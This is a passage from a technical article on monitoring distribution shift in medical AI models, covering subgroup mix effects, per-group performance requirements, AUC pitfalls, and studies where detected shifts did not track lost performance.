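The most awkward case is a disease that becomes rarer. Take a screening model with a sensitivity of 0.9, meaning that it flags 90 percent of ill patients, and a specificity of 0.9, meaning that it clears 90 percent of healthy ones. Prevalence, the share of patients who are ill, falls from 10 to 2 percent. Per 1,000 patients:

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
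| Ill patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 90/180 = 0.50 | 18/116 ≈ 0.16 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 2 |

Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are unchanged, but the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are really ill, has dropped by two thirds. If a doctor follows up each flag with an unpleasant biopsy, five in six biopsies are now unnecessary. The shift is malignant if the clinic requires, say, at least a third of flags to be right. The same shift looks better to a health service worried about missed disease, because the number of missed patients has fallen from ten to two.

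The total variation bound does not apply directly to positive predictive value, which fell by 0.34 in this example even though the distance between the two joint distributions is only 0.08. The bound applies to averages over all patients. Positive predictive value is an average over flagged patients, a small group whose make-up can change much more than that of the whole population. A requirement on positive predictive value therefore needs its own check, even when the error rate hasn't changed.

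### The objection from validation

Some researchers would reject the distinction between benign and malignant shifts. A validation study estimates the model's risk on P. That estimate applies to a clinic's patients only if they also come from P, and once a shift test rejects, they evidently do not. On this view every real shift is serious, because the clinic was relying on an estimate that no longer applies to its patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas attribute a policy of this kind to Vovk and colleagues, who propose retraining once the data stop behaving like independent draws from one distribution.

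The objection is right that a rejection removes the team's main reason for believing that the error rate is still 13 percent. But a rejection doesn't give the team a reason to believe that the error rate is above 18 percent. If any difference voided a validation, every validation would be void on the first day of use, since no clinic's patients exactly match the population the validation sample came from.

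A more workable position is that the claim weakens as the distance from P grows. By the total variation bound, a validated error rate of 13 percent guarantees at most 16 percent on any joint distribution within 0.03 of P. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves a related result for models with a setting that the team tunes on n labelled cases to keep the expected loss below a limit α. After an arbitrary shift, the expected loss is at most α plus B times the sum of the distances between each of the n cases and the new one. With 1,000 tuning cases, a distance of 0.0001 each loosens the guarantee by 0.1B. If all the tuning cases come independently from P, however, the total variation bound also applies to the tuned model, and the guarantee loosens by only 0.0001B.

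The objection is partly right, because nobody can measure the distance between joint distributions from unlabelled images. A team whose shift test has rejected should therefore not call the shift benign or malignant until labels arrive. Pouget and colleagues' method follows this rule by returning either "suitable" or "inconclusive". Retraining at once does not remove the need for labels, because the retrained model must also be validated on labelled cases from Q. Those same cases would have shown whether the old model still met its requirement.

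## Changes in the mix of subgroups

Validation data usually include patients from different hospitals, of different ages, and with and without other diseases. In a subgroup shift, all these groups are still present, but their proportions have changed. Such a shift can be harmless or seriously harmful, and the labelled validation cases often show which, because they can be used to measure how well the model performs on each group.

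### Why outlier detection misses the change

An outlier detector checks each case separately and flags any that look unlike the source data. This works for a photograph of the wrong organ, but not for a subgroup shift. Suppose a tenth of the validation patients were over 80, and the model moves to a clinic where every patient is. The validation set contained many photographs like those from the new clinic, so none of them is unusual on its own, even though the mix of ages has changed.

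Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Hidden in Plain Sight* with handwritten digits and ODIN, a widely used outlier detector that relies on a classifier's confidence. They set ODIN to accept 95 percent of the source digits. When the source contained no fives and the target contained only fives, ODIN flagged 80 percent of the target digits. When the source contained all ten digits, it flagged only 4 percent of the same fives, slightly below its 5 percent false-alarm rate on source digits. A two-sample test can detect this kind of shift because it compares whole samples.

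### Splitting the change in risk

Divide the cases into groups so that each case belongs to exactly one. Group g makes up a share $w_g$ of the source data, and the model's risk on it is $r_g$. The overall risk is the weighted sum

$$R_P(f)=\sum_g w_g r_g.$$

In the target data the shares are $w'_g$ and the risks $r'_g$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_g w'_g r_g$ splits the change in risk into two terms:

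$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\underbrace{\sum_g (w'_g-w_g)\,r_g}_{\text{mix term}}+\underbrace{\sum_g w'_g\,(r'_g-r_g)}_{\text{within-group term}}.$$

The mix term is positive if groups that the model handles badly have become more common. The within-group term is positive if the model's performance within groups has worsened on average. Economists use the same method, called Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to explain differences such as wage gaps, as *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out.

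The mix term and the within-group term can cancel. Suppose a model's error rate is 5 percent on group A and 20 percent on group B, and the groups are equally common, so its overall error rate is 12.5 percent. Then group A grows to 80 percent of patients, and the model's error rate on it doubles to 10 percent. The overall error rate falls slightly, to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 percent, because the mix term (−4.5 percentage points) outweighs the within-group term (+4 points). *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that stable overall figures can conceal this sort of decline in vulnerable groups.

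The size of each term depends on a convention. One could also multiply the change in shares by the new risks and the change in risks by the old shares, which would give terms of −0.03 and +0.025 with the same total. Both versions are valid, but a team that compares months should use the same one throughout.

In practice, only the mix term can be computed without new labels, because the group risks come from validation and the new shares come from the clinic's records. Using only these, the team in the example would predict an error rate of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. The team would need labelled cases from the clinic to find that the actual rate is 0.12.

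The split also depends on which groups the team recorded. Suppose group A contains sharp images, with an error rate of 0.02, and blurred ones, with an error rate of 0.22. If the share of blurred images in group A rises from 15 to 40 percent, the group's error rate doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, even though the error rate on each kind of image stays the same. Unless the team also recorded blur, it would see this change in the mix as a change within group A.

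### When every mix is acceptable

Suppose a requirement limits the risk to at most c. If the model meets it in every group, and the risk within each group stays the same, then for any new shares

$$R_Q(f)=\sum_g w'_g r_g\le c\sum_g w'_g=c.$$

If the model's risk is at most c in every group, no change in the mix can be malignant. If even one group has a risk above c, the model exceeds the limit at a clinic that sees only that group. So the model satisfies the requirement under every mix exactly when it satisfies it in every group. The same holds for a tolerance, with $R_P(f)+\varepsilon$ in place of c. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state in *Change is Hard* that the highest risk over all possible mixes is the risk of the worst group, so a developer who wants to be ready for any mix should minimise the worst group's risk during training.

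Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) provide figures for testing this in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*. They trained a model to find tumour cells in small image patches from Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph node biopsies from five hospitals, which prepare and stain their samples differently.

| Hospital | Test patches | Share | Accuracy |
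|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,104 | 12% | 0.926 |
| 1 | 8,412 | 8% | 0.830 |
| 2 | 16,777 | 17% | 0.889 |
| 3 | 32,243 | 32% | 0.925 |
| 4 | 30,964 | 31% | 0.759 |
| All | 100,500 | 100% | 0.860 |

The five accuracies, weighted by the number of patches, do average 0.860. If users require an accuracy of at least 0.85, the model passes on this mix, but hospitals 1 and 4 fail on their own, so some mixes must fail too. Take a laboratory that serves only hospitals 0 and 4, and let w be the share of patches from hospital 4. It needs

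$$0.926(1-w)+0.759\,w\ge 0.85,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\le\frac{0.076}{0.167}\approx 0.455.$$

The weaker hospital may supply at most about 45 percent of the cases. If all five hospitals stay and hospital 4's share grows while the others shrink proportionally, the limit is about 38 percent, only seven percentage points above hospital 4's share in the test data.

The shift tests in this study do not distinguish shifts that raise accuracy from shifts that lower it. In the simulations, the model moved from all five hospitals to one. The domain classifier reliably detected every such move, and MMD did well with about 50 patches or more, while KS tests on the model's outputs were much weaker. A move to hospital 3 would raise accuracy to 0.925, and a move to hospital 4 would lower it to 0.759. The 2022 paper used hospital 3 for its experiments because accuracy had dropped there, yet in 2023 hospital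 3 had almost the highest accuracy. Unless the hospitals were renumbered, this shows that subgroup risks can differ a lot from one trained model to the next, so a retrained model needs new subgroup figures.

The any-mix result requires groups that cover all cases without overlapping. Teams often check one attribute at a time, which is not enough. Suppose the limit on the error rate is 0.15 and four kinds of image are equally common: sharp images of men (error rate 0.05), blurred images of men (0.20), sharp images of women (0.20) and blurred images of women (0.05). Men, women, sharp images and blurred images each have an error rate of 0.125, so every check passes. A clinic that takes only blurred images of men still gets an error rate of 0.20.

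### Sensitivity and its different weights

Overall accuracy weights each group by its share of cases. Sensitivity concerns only the ill, so it weights each group by its share of ill patients. If $\pi_g$ is the prevalence in group g and $s_g$ the sensitivity there, then

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\sum_g w_g\,\pi_g\,s_g}{\sum_g w_g\,\pi_g}.$$

Cervical smear data show how much the mix of subgroups can affect a test's overall sensitivity. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed 1,781 women who had a smear and then a more thorough examination. Of the 1,320 who came for routine screening, 70 had the disease, and the smear detected 70 percent of those cases. Of the 461 who came to a referral clinic after an abnormal smear, 285 had the disease, and the smear detected 93 percent of those cases. Overall sensitivity was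 about 88 percent, because the clinic saw only a quarter of the women but four fifths of those with the disease. Weighting the two sensitivities by the total number of women in each group would give 76 percent, which is too low. If the clinic's share of women fell from 26 to 10 percent, overall sensitivity would fall to about 83 percent with no change within either group.

These weights are still non-negative and add up to 1, so the any-mix result also holds for sensitivity. However, a small group of patients can dominate the average.

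Doctors have described such changes as the spectrum effect since 1978. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that patients close to the diagnostic threshold are the easiest to misclassify, so a test looks better in a hospital where most cases are advanced. In the paper's hypothetical example, a doctor reads two studies of the same test for bacterial infection. The first compared hospital patients who had an infection with orthopaedic patients, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent each. The second sampled the general population, and found 72 and 92 percent. If a tenth of the doctor's patients have an infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78 percent chance of infection according to the first study's figures, but 50 percent according to the second's. The earlier example, in which a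 screening model kept its sensitivity of 0.9 while the disease became rarer, therefore assumed that the mix of mild and severe cases stayed the same.

### Why AUC is different

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one. It is popular because it needs no cutoff. But the two patients in a pair may come from different groups. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) gives a six-case example in which this is true of five of the nine pairs. The AUC within each group doesn't measure how the model ranks those five pairs.

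The any-mix result therefore fails for AUC. Suppose two hospitals are the same size and half the patients at each are ill. Within each hospital, the model ranks every ill patient above every healthy one, so both AUCs are 1. But it gives everyone at hospital B a higher score than anyone at hospital A, perhaps because of B's scanner. An ill patient from A then always ranks below a healthy patient from B. Such pairs make up a quarter of all pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, build this example for any number of groups. With ten equal groups, the pooled AUC is 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

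They also looked for the problem in real scores from 35 methods of estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answers, using 11,019 answers from four tasks, including school mathematics and trivia. In 66 of the comparisons between two methods, one method had the higher AUC in every task but the lower AUC under some mix of the tasks. Giving each method the same distribution of scores in every task removed all 66 reversals, though this adjustment can discard real differences in risk between groups. A simpler way to ensure that a requirement met in every group is also met under any mix is to set it on a measure that averages over individual cases. Sudjianto and Liu recommend using the Brier score and the logarithmic loss alongside AUC for this reason.

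### Subgroup shifts in retinal images

The retinal study by Koch and colleagues covers these points together, because its 130,486 images came with unusually detailed records. The researchers trained the grading model on 78,126 images, tuned it on 26,210 and tested it on the remaining 26,150. They measured its accuracy over the five grades and how well it detects referable retinopathy (grade 2 or higher). In this study, co-morbidities include other eye diseases, such as cataract and glaucoma.

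| Subgroup | Share of test images | Five-grade accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Women | 60% | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Men | 40% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Latin American | 70% | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| White | 11% | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| African descent | 8% | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Asian | 5% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Indian | 5% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
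| Multi-racial | 1% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Native American | 1% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Excellent image quality | 19% | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Good image quality | 41% | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Adequate image quality | 40% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| No co-morbidities | 90% | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Co-morbidities | 10% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The groups rank very differently on accuracy and sensitivity. Indian patients have the lowest accuracy and the highest sensitivity of any ethnic group, while White patients are among the best on accuracy and among the worst on sensitivity. A shift towards patients with co-morbidities lowers accuracy from 0.87 to 0.84 but raises sensitivity from 0.66 to 0.82. This shift is malignant for a clinic that tolerates a drop in accuracy of at most 0.02, but an improvement for one that mainly wants to avoid missing disease. Patients with co-morbidities supply only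 a tenth of the images but must account for roughly a third of the referable cases, because the overall sensitivity of 0.66 lies a third of the way from 0.58, the sensitivity for patients without co-morbidities, to 0.82.

Suppose the clinic requires a five-grade accuracy of at least 0.80. Every ethnic group meets this, so any mix of these groups would too, as long as the figures are right and the accuracy within each group stays the same. But accuracy varies much more when the same images are grouped by their true grade. The model was right for 99 percent of the healthy images, but for only 12 percent of grade 1, 63 percent of grade 2, 4 percent of grade 3 and 19 percent of grade 4. The overall accuracy of 0.87 depends on 79 percent of the images being healthy. At a clinic with sicker patients, accuracy could fall far below 0.80 without any change in the ethnic mix.

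To find out which subgroup shifts the tests can detect, the researchers drew target samples from one subgroup at a time and compared them with samples from the whole population. With 1,000 images for training the domain classifier or the MMD kernel, the detection rates were:

| Target sample | Accuracy (0.87 overall) | Domain classifier, 100 test images | Domain classifier, 500 test images | MMD, 100 test images | MMD, 500 test images |
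|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-morbidities only | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Adequate quality only | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| A single ethnic group | 0.83 to 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Women only | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

KS tests on the grading model's outputs had as much power as the domain classifier to detect shifts in co-morbidities, but less power against most other shifts. They need no training images from the target, which is convenient for a manufacturer that has just entered a market.

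The shift to women was by far the hardest to detect. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and neither MMD nor the KS tests could detect the change. The domain classifier needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 0.79 with 500 test images. In the 2023 study, which used the full training set, it reached 1.00. This shift slightly raises accuracy, so missing it does little harm. But a shift to men would lower accuracy to 0.85 and would presumably be just as hard to detect.

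Shifts to groups that were rare in the source data were easier to detect. The domain classifier and MMD detected a shift to White patients every time with 100 training images, and shifts to Asian patients or patients of African descent with 500. For Latin American patients, who already supplied 70 percent of the source images, the domain classifier needed 2,000, and the other tests failed. Koch and colleagues suggest that a group the source data barely contain resembles truly new data. They also ran the tests on images too poor to grade, which the source data did not contain. All three tests detected these every time with 100 training images and at most 200 test images.

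What makes a subgroup shift detectable is therefore how different the group looks and how rare it was before.

### Requirements for each subgroup

Setting a requirement for each subgroup guards against changes in the mix, and it also protects patients in subgroups where the model performs poorly. In the Camelyon17 data, the model's accuracy at hospital 4 is 0.759, however many patients come from the other hospitals. The model could still meet an overall requirement of 0.85, but it would fail if that requirement applied to each hospital. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a 2026 guide for evaluators, recommends that manufacturers plan subgroup monitoring before they release a device and include technical groups, such as scanner brands, as well as demographic ones.

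The main difficulty is the number of labels required. Estimating an accuracy of about 0.87 to within two percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes roughly 1,090 independent labelled images. Seven ethnic groups would need about 7,600 if the team samples each group separately. If it labels patients at random, it must label about 109,000 images to find 1,090 from a group with a share of 1 percent. Sensitivity requires even more labels per group because only referable cases count towards it. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.66 to within five points takes about 345 referable cases per group, or about 2,400 images, since some 14 percent of the retinal images were referable. The lowest sensitivity in the retinal study, 0.50 for Native American patients, comes from 261 images, of which perhaps 45 were referable. Even if those images were independent, the true figure could be from about 0.36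 to 0.64.

Testing many subgroups also raises the overall chance of a false alarm, as testing the five grades separately did. If the team applies a Bonferroni correction, it needs even more labels to detect a real failure.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, reduce the number of tests with a method called SHIFT. The user chooses a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance, and the null hypothesis is that no subgroup above that size has lost more performance than the tolerance. SHIFT uses part of the labelled data to find the subgroup that seems to have lost the most performance, then tests only that subgroup on the rest. It runs one such test for changes in the inputs and another for changes in the labels given the inputs. In simulations with 8,000 labelled cases from each population, SHIFT detected subgroup harm from changed inputs in 94 percent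 of runs, compared with 46 percent for MMD, and from changed labels in 56 percent, compared with 6 percent for MMD.

Singh and colleagues then applied the test to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When the model moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1 percent on average. In one subgroup, which made up 42 percent of the new patients, it fell by 15.4 percent. The test flagged the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the test for changed inputs no longer found a significant drop in any subgroup.

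Raising the worst group's performance can also make other measures worse. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 data sets. The algorithms improved worst-group accuracy only for some types of shift, and higher worst-group accuracy came with worse results on other measures, such as the lowest precision for any class.

A team that cannot meet a requirement for every group can instead state which mixes its claim covers, for example "hospital 4 supplies at most 38 percent of patches". This protects average performance, but the model may still perform poorly for hospital 4's patients. Movahhedrad and colleagues sensibly require that the range of mixes be justified by something outside the data, since anyone can pick a flattering range after seeing the results.

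### Subgroups that nobody recorded

Most teams do not have records as good as the retinal study's. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States. Fewer than 4 percent of the devices came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19 percent came with results by age. Even good records may lack the attribute that matters, such as the patient's position during an X-ray.

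Bissoto and colleagues therefore searched for subgroups in the images themselves. They used 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. CLIP, a general-purpose image model, turned each X-ray into a list of features. A clustering algorithm then sorted the X-rays into 15 groups, putting together those with similar features and similar predictions from the heart model. The grouping needs no disease labels, so a team can repeat it on images from a clinic. Labels are needed afterwards to measure the model's performance in each group.

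Among the groups defined by recorded attributes, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 and sensitivity from 0.39 to 0.60. Among the discovered groups, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 and sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.98. Part of this difference comes from the clustering method. The group with an accuracy of 0.61 has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02, so it consists almost entirely of X-rays that the model classified as positive. Its accuracy is roughly the share of those classifications that were correct, which can be calculated without clustering. The discovered groups were also mostly smaller, and results for smaller groups vary more by chance.

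Other discoveries are harder to dismiss. In a group of mostly heavy men, the model caught only about 10 percent of enlarged hearts, compared with 47 percent overall, a difference too large to be explained by the uncertainty of about ten points either way. Another group on which the model did poorly included many patients with pacemakers. An earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), found a group of 738 skin lesions on which a cancer classifier was right only 5 percent of the time. Just 17 were malignant, so the classifier must have called nearly all the harmless ones cancer. Grouping the lesions by recorded attributes, including colour and size, had not revealed this failure.

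The true hidden groups in real data are unknown, so the researchers also ran a test in which they knew the groups. They added two artefacts to chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, and made both more common in patients with the disease. Grouping the images by only one artefact missed most of the difference in accuracy. The clustering separated all four combinations of the artefacts without using labels for either.

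A common objection is that a cluster may mean nothing to a doctor. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues that discovered groups can be "clinically opaque" and links its own groups to attributes that people can interpret. The chest X-ray results partly support this objection. Two groups had similar recorded attributes, and tubes and other support devices were common in both, but their sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points and nothing in the records accounted for the difference.

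When a group is unexplained, Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending its patients to a specialist and having an expert look for what the images have in common. They also retrained the heart model to do better on the group with many pacemakers, and the model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker patients rose from 70.0 to 73.2 percent. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, though, so the gain could be due to chance.

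## Experiments in which detected shifts and lost performance come apart

Measuring how often a shift test detects harmless shifts requires running the test and scoring the model against labels on the same data. Most studies that do both use chest X-rays or tissue images. In several of them, tests on the images detected shifts that caused little or no drop in the model's performance, and the size of a shift was a poor predictor of the size of the drop.

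### A change that the final layer ignores

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built a shift that cannot affect the model at all. They used two public neural networks that look for five findings in chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart. Each network turns an X-ray into 1,024 numbers, its internal representation h. A final layer then computes one score per finding, called a logit, as a weighted sum of those numbers:

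$$z=Wh+b,$$

where W holds the weights and b the constants. A fixed formula turns each logit into a probability.

Many different representations give the same logits. For example, if a representation has two numbers and the final layer computes $2h_1+h_2$, then (3, 4) and (4, 2) both give 10. Adding (1, −2) to the representation of every image changes every representation without changing any output. In the real networks, 1,019 of the 1,024 dimensions have no effect on the five logits.

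The experiment had four steps:

1. Find the direction v in which the representations of the reference images vary most.
2. Remove the part of v that affects the outputs, which leaves $v_{\text{null}}=v-W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{+}Wv$. The plus sign denotes a generalised matrix inverse, and the formula guarantees that $Wv_{\text{null}}=0$.
3. Add a multiple of $v_{\text{null}}$ to the representation of each of 2,000 X-rays. The three step sizes were 0.25, 0.5 and 1 times the median distance of a representation from the average one.
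4. Compare the altered X-rays with the originals, using one MMD test on the representation (compressed to 64 numbers) and another on the five logits.

A strict version of the control, added after the main analysis, preserved all 18 outputs of each network rather than only the five under study. Two networks and three step sizes gave six cases. The representation test raised an alarm in all six and the logit test in none. The Brier score, computed here from the predicted probability of each finding, changed by less than a billionth.

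The logit test compared numbers that were identical up to rounding, so it could hardly have detected a shift. The representation test correctly detected a large difference between the distributions, but that difference had no effect on the losses. The researchers had moved the representations by a realistic amount, since for each network the resulting MMD values fell between the 60th and 97th percentiles of those produced by ordinary changes to the images.

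The representation test also missed one kind of shift. It raised no alarm in six attempts when Badea and colleagues chose an ignored direction that the compression to 64 numbers discards.

### Thirty ways to alter an X-ray

Ordinary changes to an image affect both the directions the final layer uses and those it ignores. Badea and colleagues altered the X-rays in ten ways, including brightness, blur, noise, rotation and a patch over the centre, each at three strengths. They compared 200 altered X-rays with 200 reference X-rays. Across both networks, the representation test raised an alarm in 97 percent of the 60 cases and the logit test in 52 percent. False alarms do not explain the gap, because each test raised an alarm in only one or two of 30 comparisons on unaltered X-rays.

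For a typical alteration, about 87 percent of the change in the representation, measured by squared length, was in directions that do not affect the five logits. The other 13 percent is far more than the 0.5 percent expected from a change in a random direction, so the alterations were relevant to the task.

An alarm rate of 97 percent counts alarms about benign and harmful shifts together. The clearest figures on how many alarms were about benign shifts come from two further networks, ConvNeXtV2-Atto and MobileViT-XS, which the team added as an exploratory check. The representation test raised an alarm for 28 of the 30 alterations in ConvNeXtV2-Atto and 29 in MobileViT-XS. But half of the alterations raised the Brier score by no more than 0.0006 in ConvNeXtV2-Atto and 0.0004 in MobileViT-XS. If a clinic tolerated a rise of 0.001, at least 27 of the 57 alarms would have been about benign shifts.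 The largest rises were 0.013 in ConvNeXtV2-Atto and 0.008 in MobileViT-XS.

### Which signals predicted the damage

A signal might still be useful if larger values went with greater harm. To check, Badea and colleagues fitted a simple regression for each signal on nine kinds of alteration in one of the two main networks, then predicted the rise in the Brier score from the tenth kind in the other. Predictions from the change in the network's average probabilities were off by 0.0068 on average, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that always predicted the average rise. The change in the average logits and the MMD on the probabilities also beat the baseline after a correction for multiple comparisons, but neither signal from the representation did.

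Part of this success is built in, because the Brier score is itself computed from the probabilities. The ranking changed when the researchers predicted losses in AUC, or in F1 at a fixed cutoff. The table gives each signal's error as a multiple of the baseline's, so values below 1 are better than the baseline:

| Signal | Brier score | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
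| Change in average logits | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on logits | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Change in average representation | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on representation | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The best signal for the Brier score was the worst for AUC and F1. Another control in the study helps explain this. The researchers added the same constant to every X-ray's logits, which raised the Brier score by up to 0.0014 but left AUC unchanged because the X-rays kept their order. Average probabilities can therefore change a lot without any loss of AUC. The representation was only slightly better than the other signals for AUC, since MMD did about equally well on all three kinds of data. The comparisons for AUC and F1 were also unplanned and had no significance tests.

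A more serious weakness is that the main networks reached average AUCs of only 0.733 and 0.714 on the unaltered X-rays, below the protocol's minimum of 0.75. The protocol had no rule for this outcome, so the team kept both networks and narrowed its claims. The algebra of the control holds for a network of any quality, but the predictions of harm might have come out differently with better classifiers. The control gave the same result in the two further networks, which reached 0.765 and 0.772, with six alarms from the representation test and none from the logit test. The ranking of signals was less consistent. Average probabilities still predicted the Brier score best, but this time the representation signals also beat the baseline. The study also covers neither new patient populations nor concept shift, because all 30 alterations were made by computer and left the labels unchanged.

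### The pandemic in two hospital systems

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Lung patterns typical of COVID-19 suddenly became common, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. The model predicted 14 findings, and software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. An MMD test on image features and model outputs together compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one. The test detected the first wave after a delay, but the model's AUC, averaged over the findings, barely changed.

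The researchers also made artificial shifts by adding extra patients from one group to samples of 4,000 X-rays. The test detected a 5 percent addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected added inpatients or patients over 65 only when the addition reached 30 percent. Average AUC also stayed fairly stable in most of these shifts. When the extra patients came from one particular hospital site, all the averaged performance measures changed by less than 3 percent, but F1 for individual findings changed more.

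Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor detector of drift (a shift over time). They recommend monitoring the inputs as well as performance, and one of their reasons applies even to a hospital that has labels. Suppose a model is wrong for 10 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and the hospital scores it every month on 90 men and 10 women, which gives an estimated error rate of 11 percent. If women become 90 percent of the patients but the monthly sample stays the same, the estimate stays at 11 percent while the true rate rises to 19 percent. A shift test would prompt the hospital to change its sample.

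A stable average AUC does not prove that the pandemic was a benign shift for every purpose, because an average over 14 findings can hide a loss in one of them, and AUC does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) reports results for single findings during the same pandemic, based on 90,581 X-ray exams from Massachusetts General Hospital. AUC for an enlarged heart fell and stayed low, while AUC for lung opacity improved. The fall probably happened because the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20 percent to over 40 percent. Hearts look larger in this view, which makes an enlarged one harder to recognise.

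Their drift score combines changes in image features, model outputs and metadata such as the X-ray view. An earlier version, *CheXstray* (2022), tracked model performance in tests on public X-ray collections. At Massachusetts General the relationship was weaker. AUC for detecting an enlarged heart was within its normal range in 71 percent of the 30-day windows with a drift score below the alarm threshold, and in 5 percent of those with a score above it. For edema (fluid in the lungs) the figures were 85 and 81 percent. For a collapsed lung, AUC never left its normal range, which was very wide.

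Merkow and colleagues call a high score a sensitive but not specific sign of changed performance. "Sensitive" overstates the result for enlarged heart, where AUC was outside its normal range in 29 percent of the windows without an alarm. The windows are also far from independent, because each overlaps the next by 29 days and almost all the high scores follow a single event.

### Two unfamiliar scanners

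In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of tissue images and descriptions. The model classifies an image by comparing it with descriptions of tumour tissue and normal tissue and choosing the closer match. The test images came from Camelyon17, the lymph node collection introduced earlier. Images from three hospitals that share a scanner type served as the reference, and the other two hospitals each used a different scanner.

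The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of the two new hospitals, with tumour in half of the images. They measured how far each batch was from the reference images and divided this by the distance for random batches from the reference hospitals. One measure was the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies.

| | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
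|---|---|---|
| MMD, relative to reference batches | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to reference batches | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Both shifts were very large, and a simple domain classifier easily told the new images from the old. Yet the model's performance fell sharply at one hospital and rose slightly at the other, even though the second hospital's images were farther from the old ones by Mahalanobis distance. Guan and Zhou argue that this can happen because a distance is unsigned, so it cannot distinguish harder images from easier ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) makes the same point about models for tabular data, after experiments with benign shifts in income and hospital readmission records.

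The last row of the table shows a signal that did have the right sign. Average confidence is twice the mean distance of the predicted tumour probability from 0.5, so it is 0 for a model that is always undecided and 1 for one that is always certain. It fell where AUC fell and rose where AUC rose. Guan and Zhou conclude that confidence is a useful complement to shift tests. Their evidence for this is thin, however, because the 40 batches come from only two hospitals. A signal that went up or down by coin toss would match the change in AUC at both hospitals one time in four. (A later section covers methods that estimate harm without labels.)

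### Distance as a forecast of performance

Detected shifts do not always coincide with lost performance outside medicine either. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested detectors on a model that estimates the state of a radio channel, with each detector set to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. A detector that monitored the inputs raised an alarm in 43 percent of the time windows from a type of channel on which the model did no worse than usual, but in only 13 percent of the windows in which the model's errors had grown severely. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) applied detectors of AI-written text to the output of unfamiliar language models. The detectors tended to lose less AUC on the more distant text, by all three distance measures in the study.

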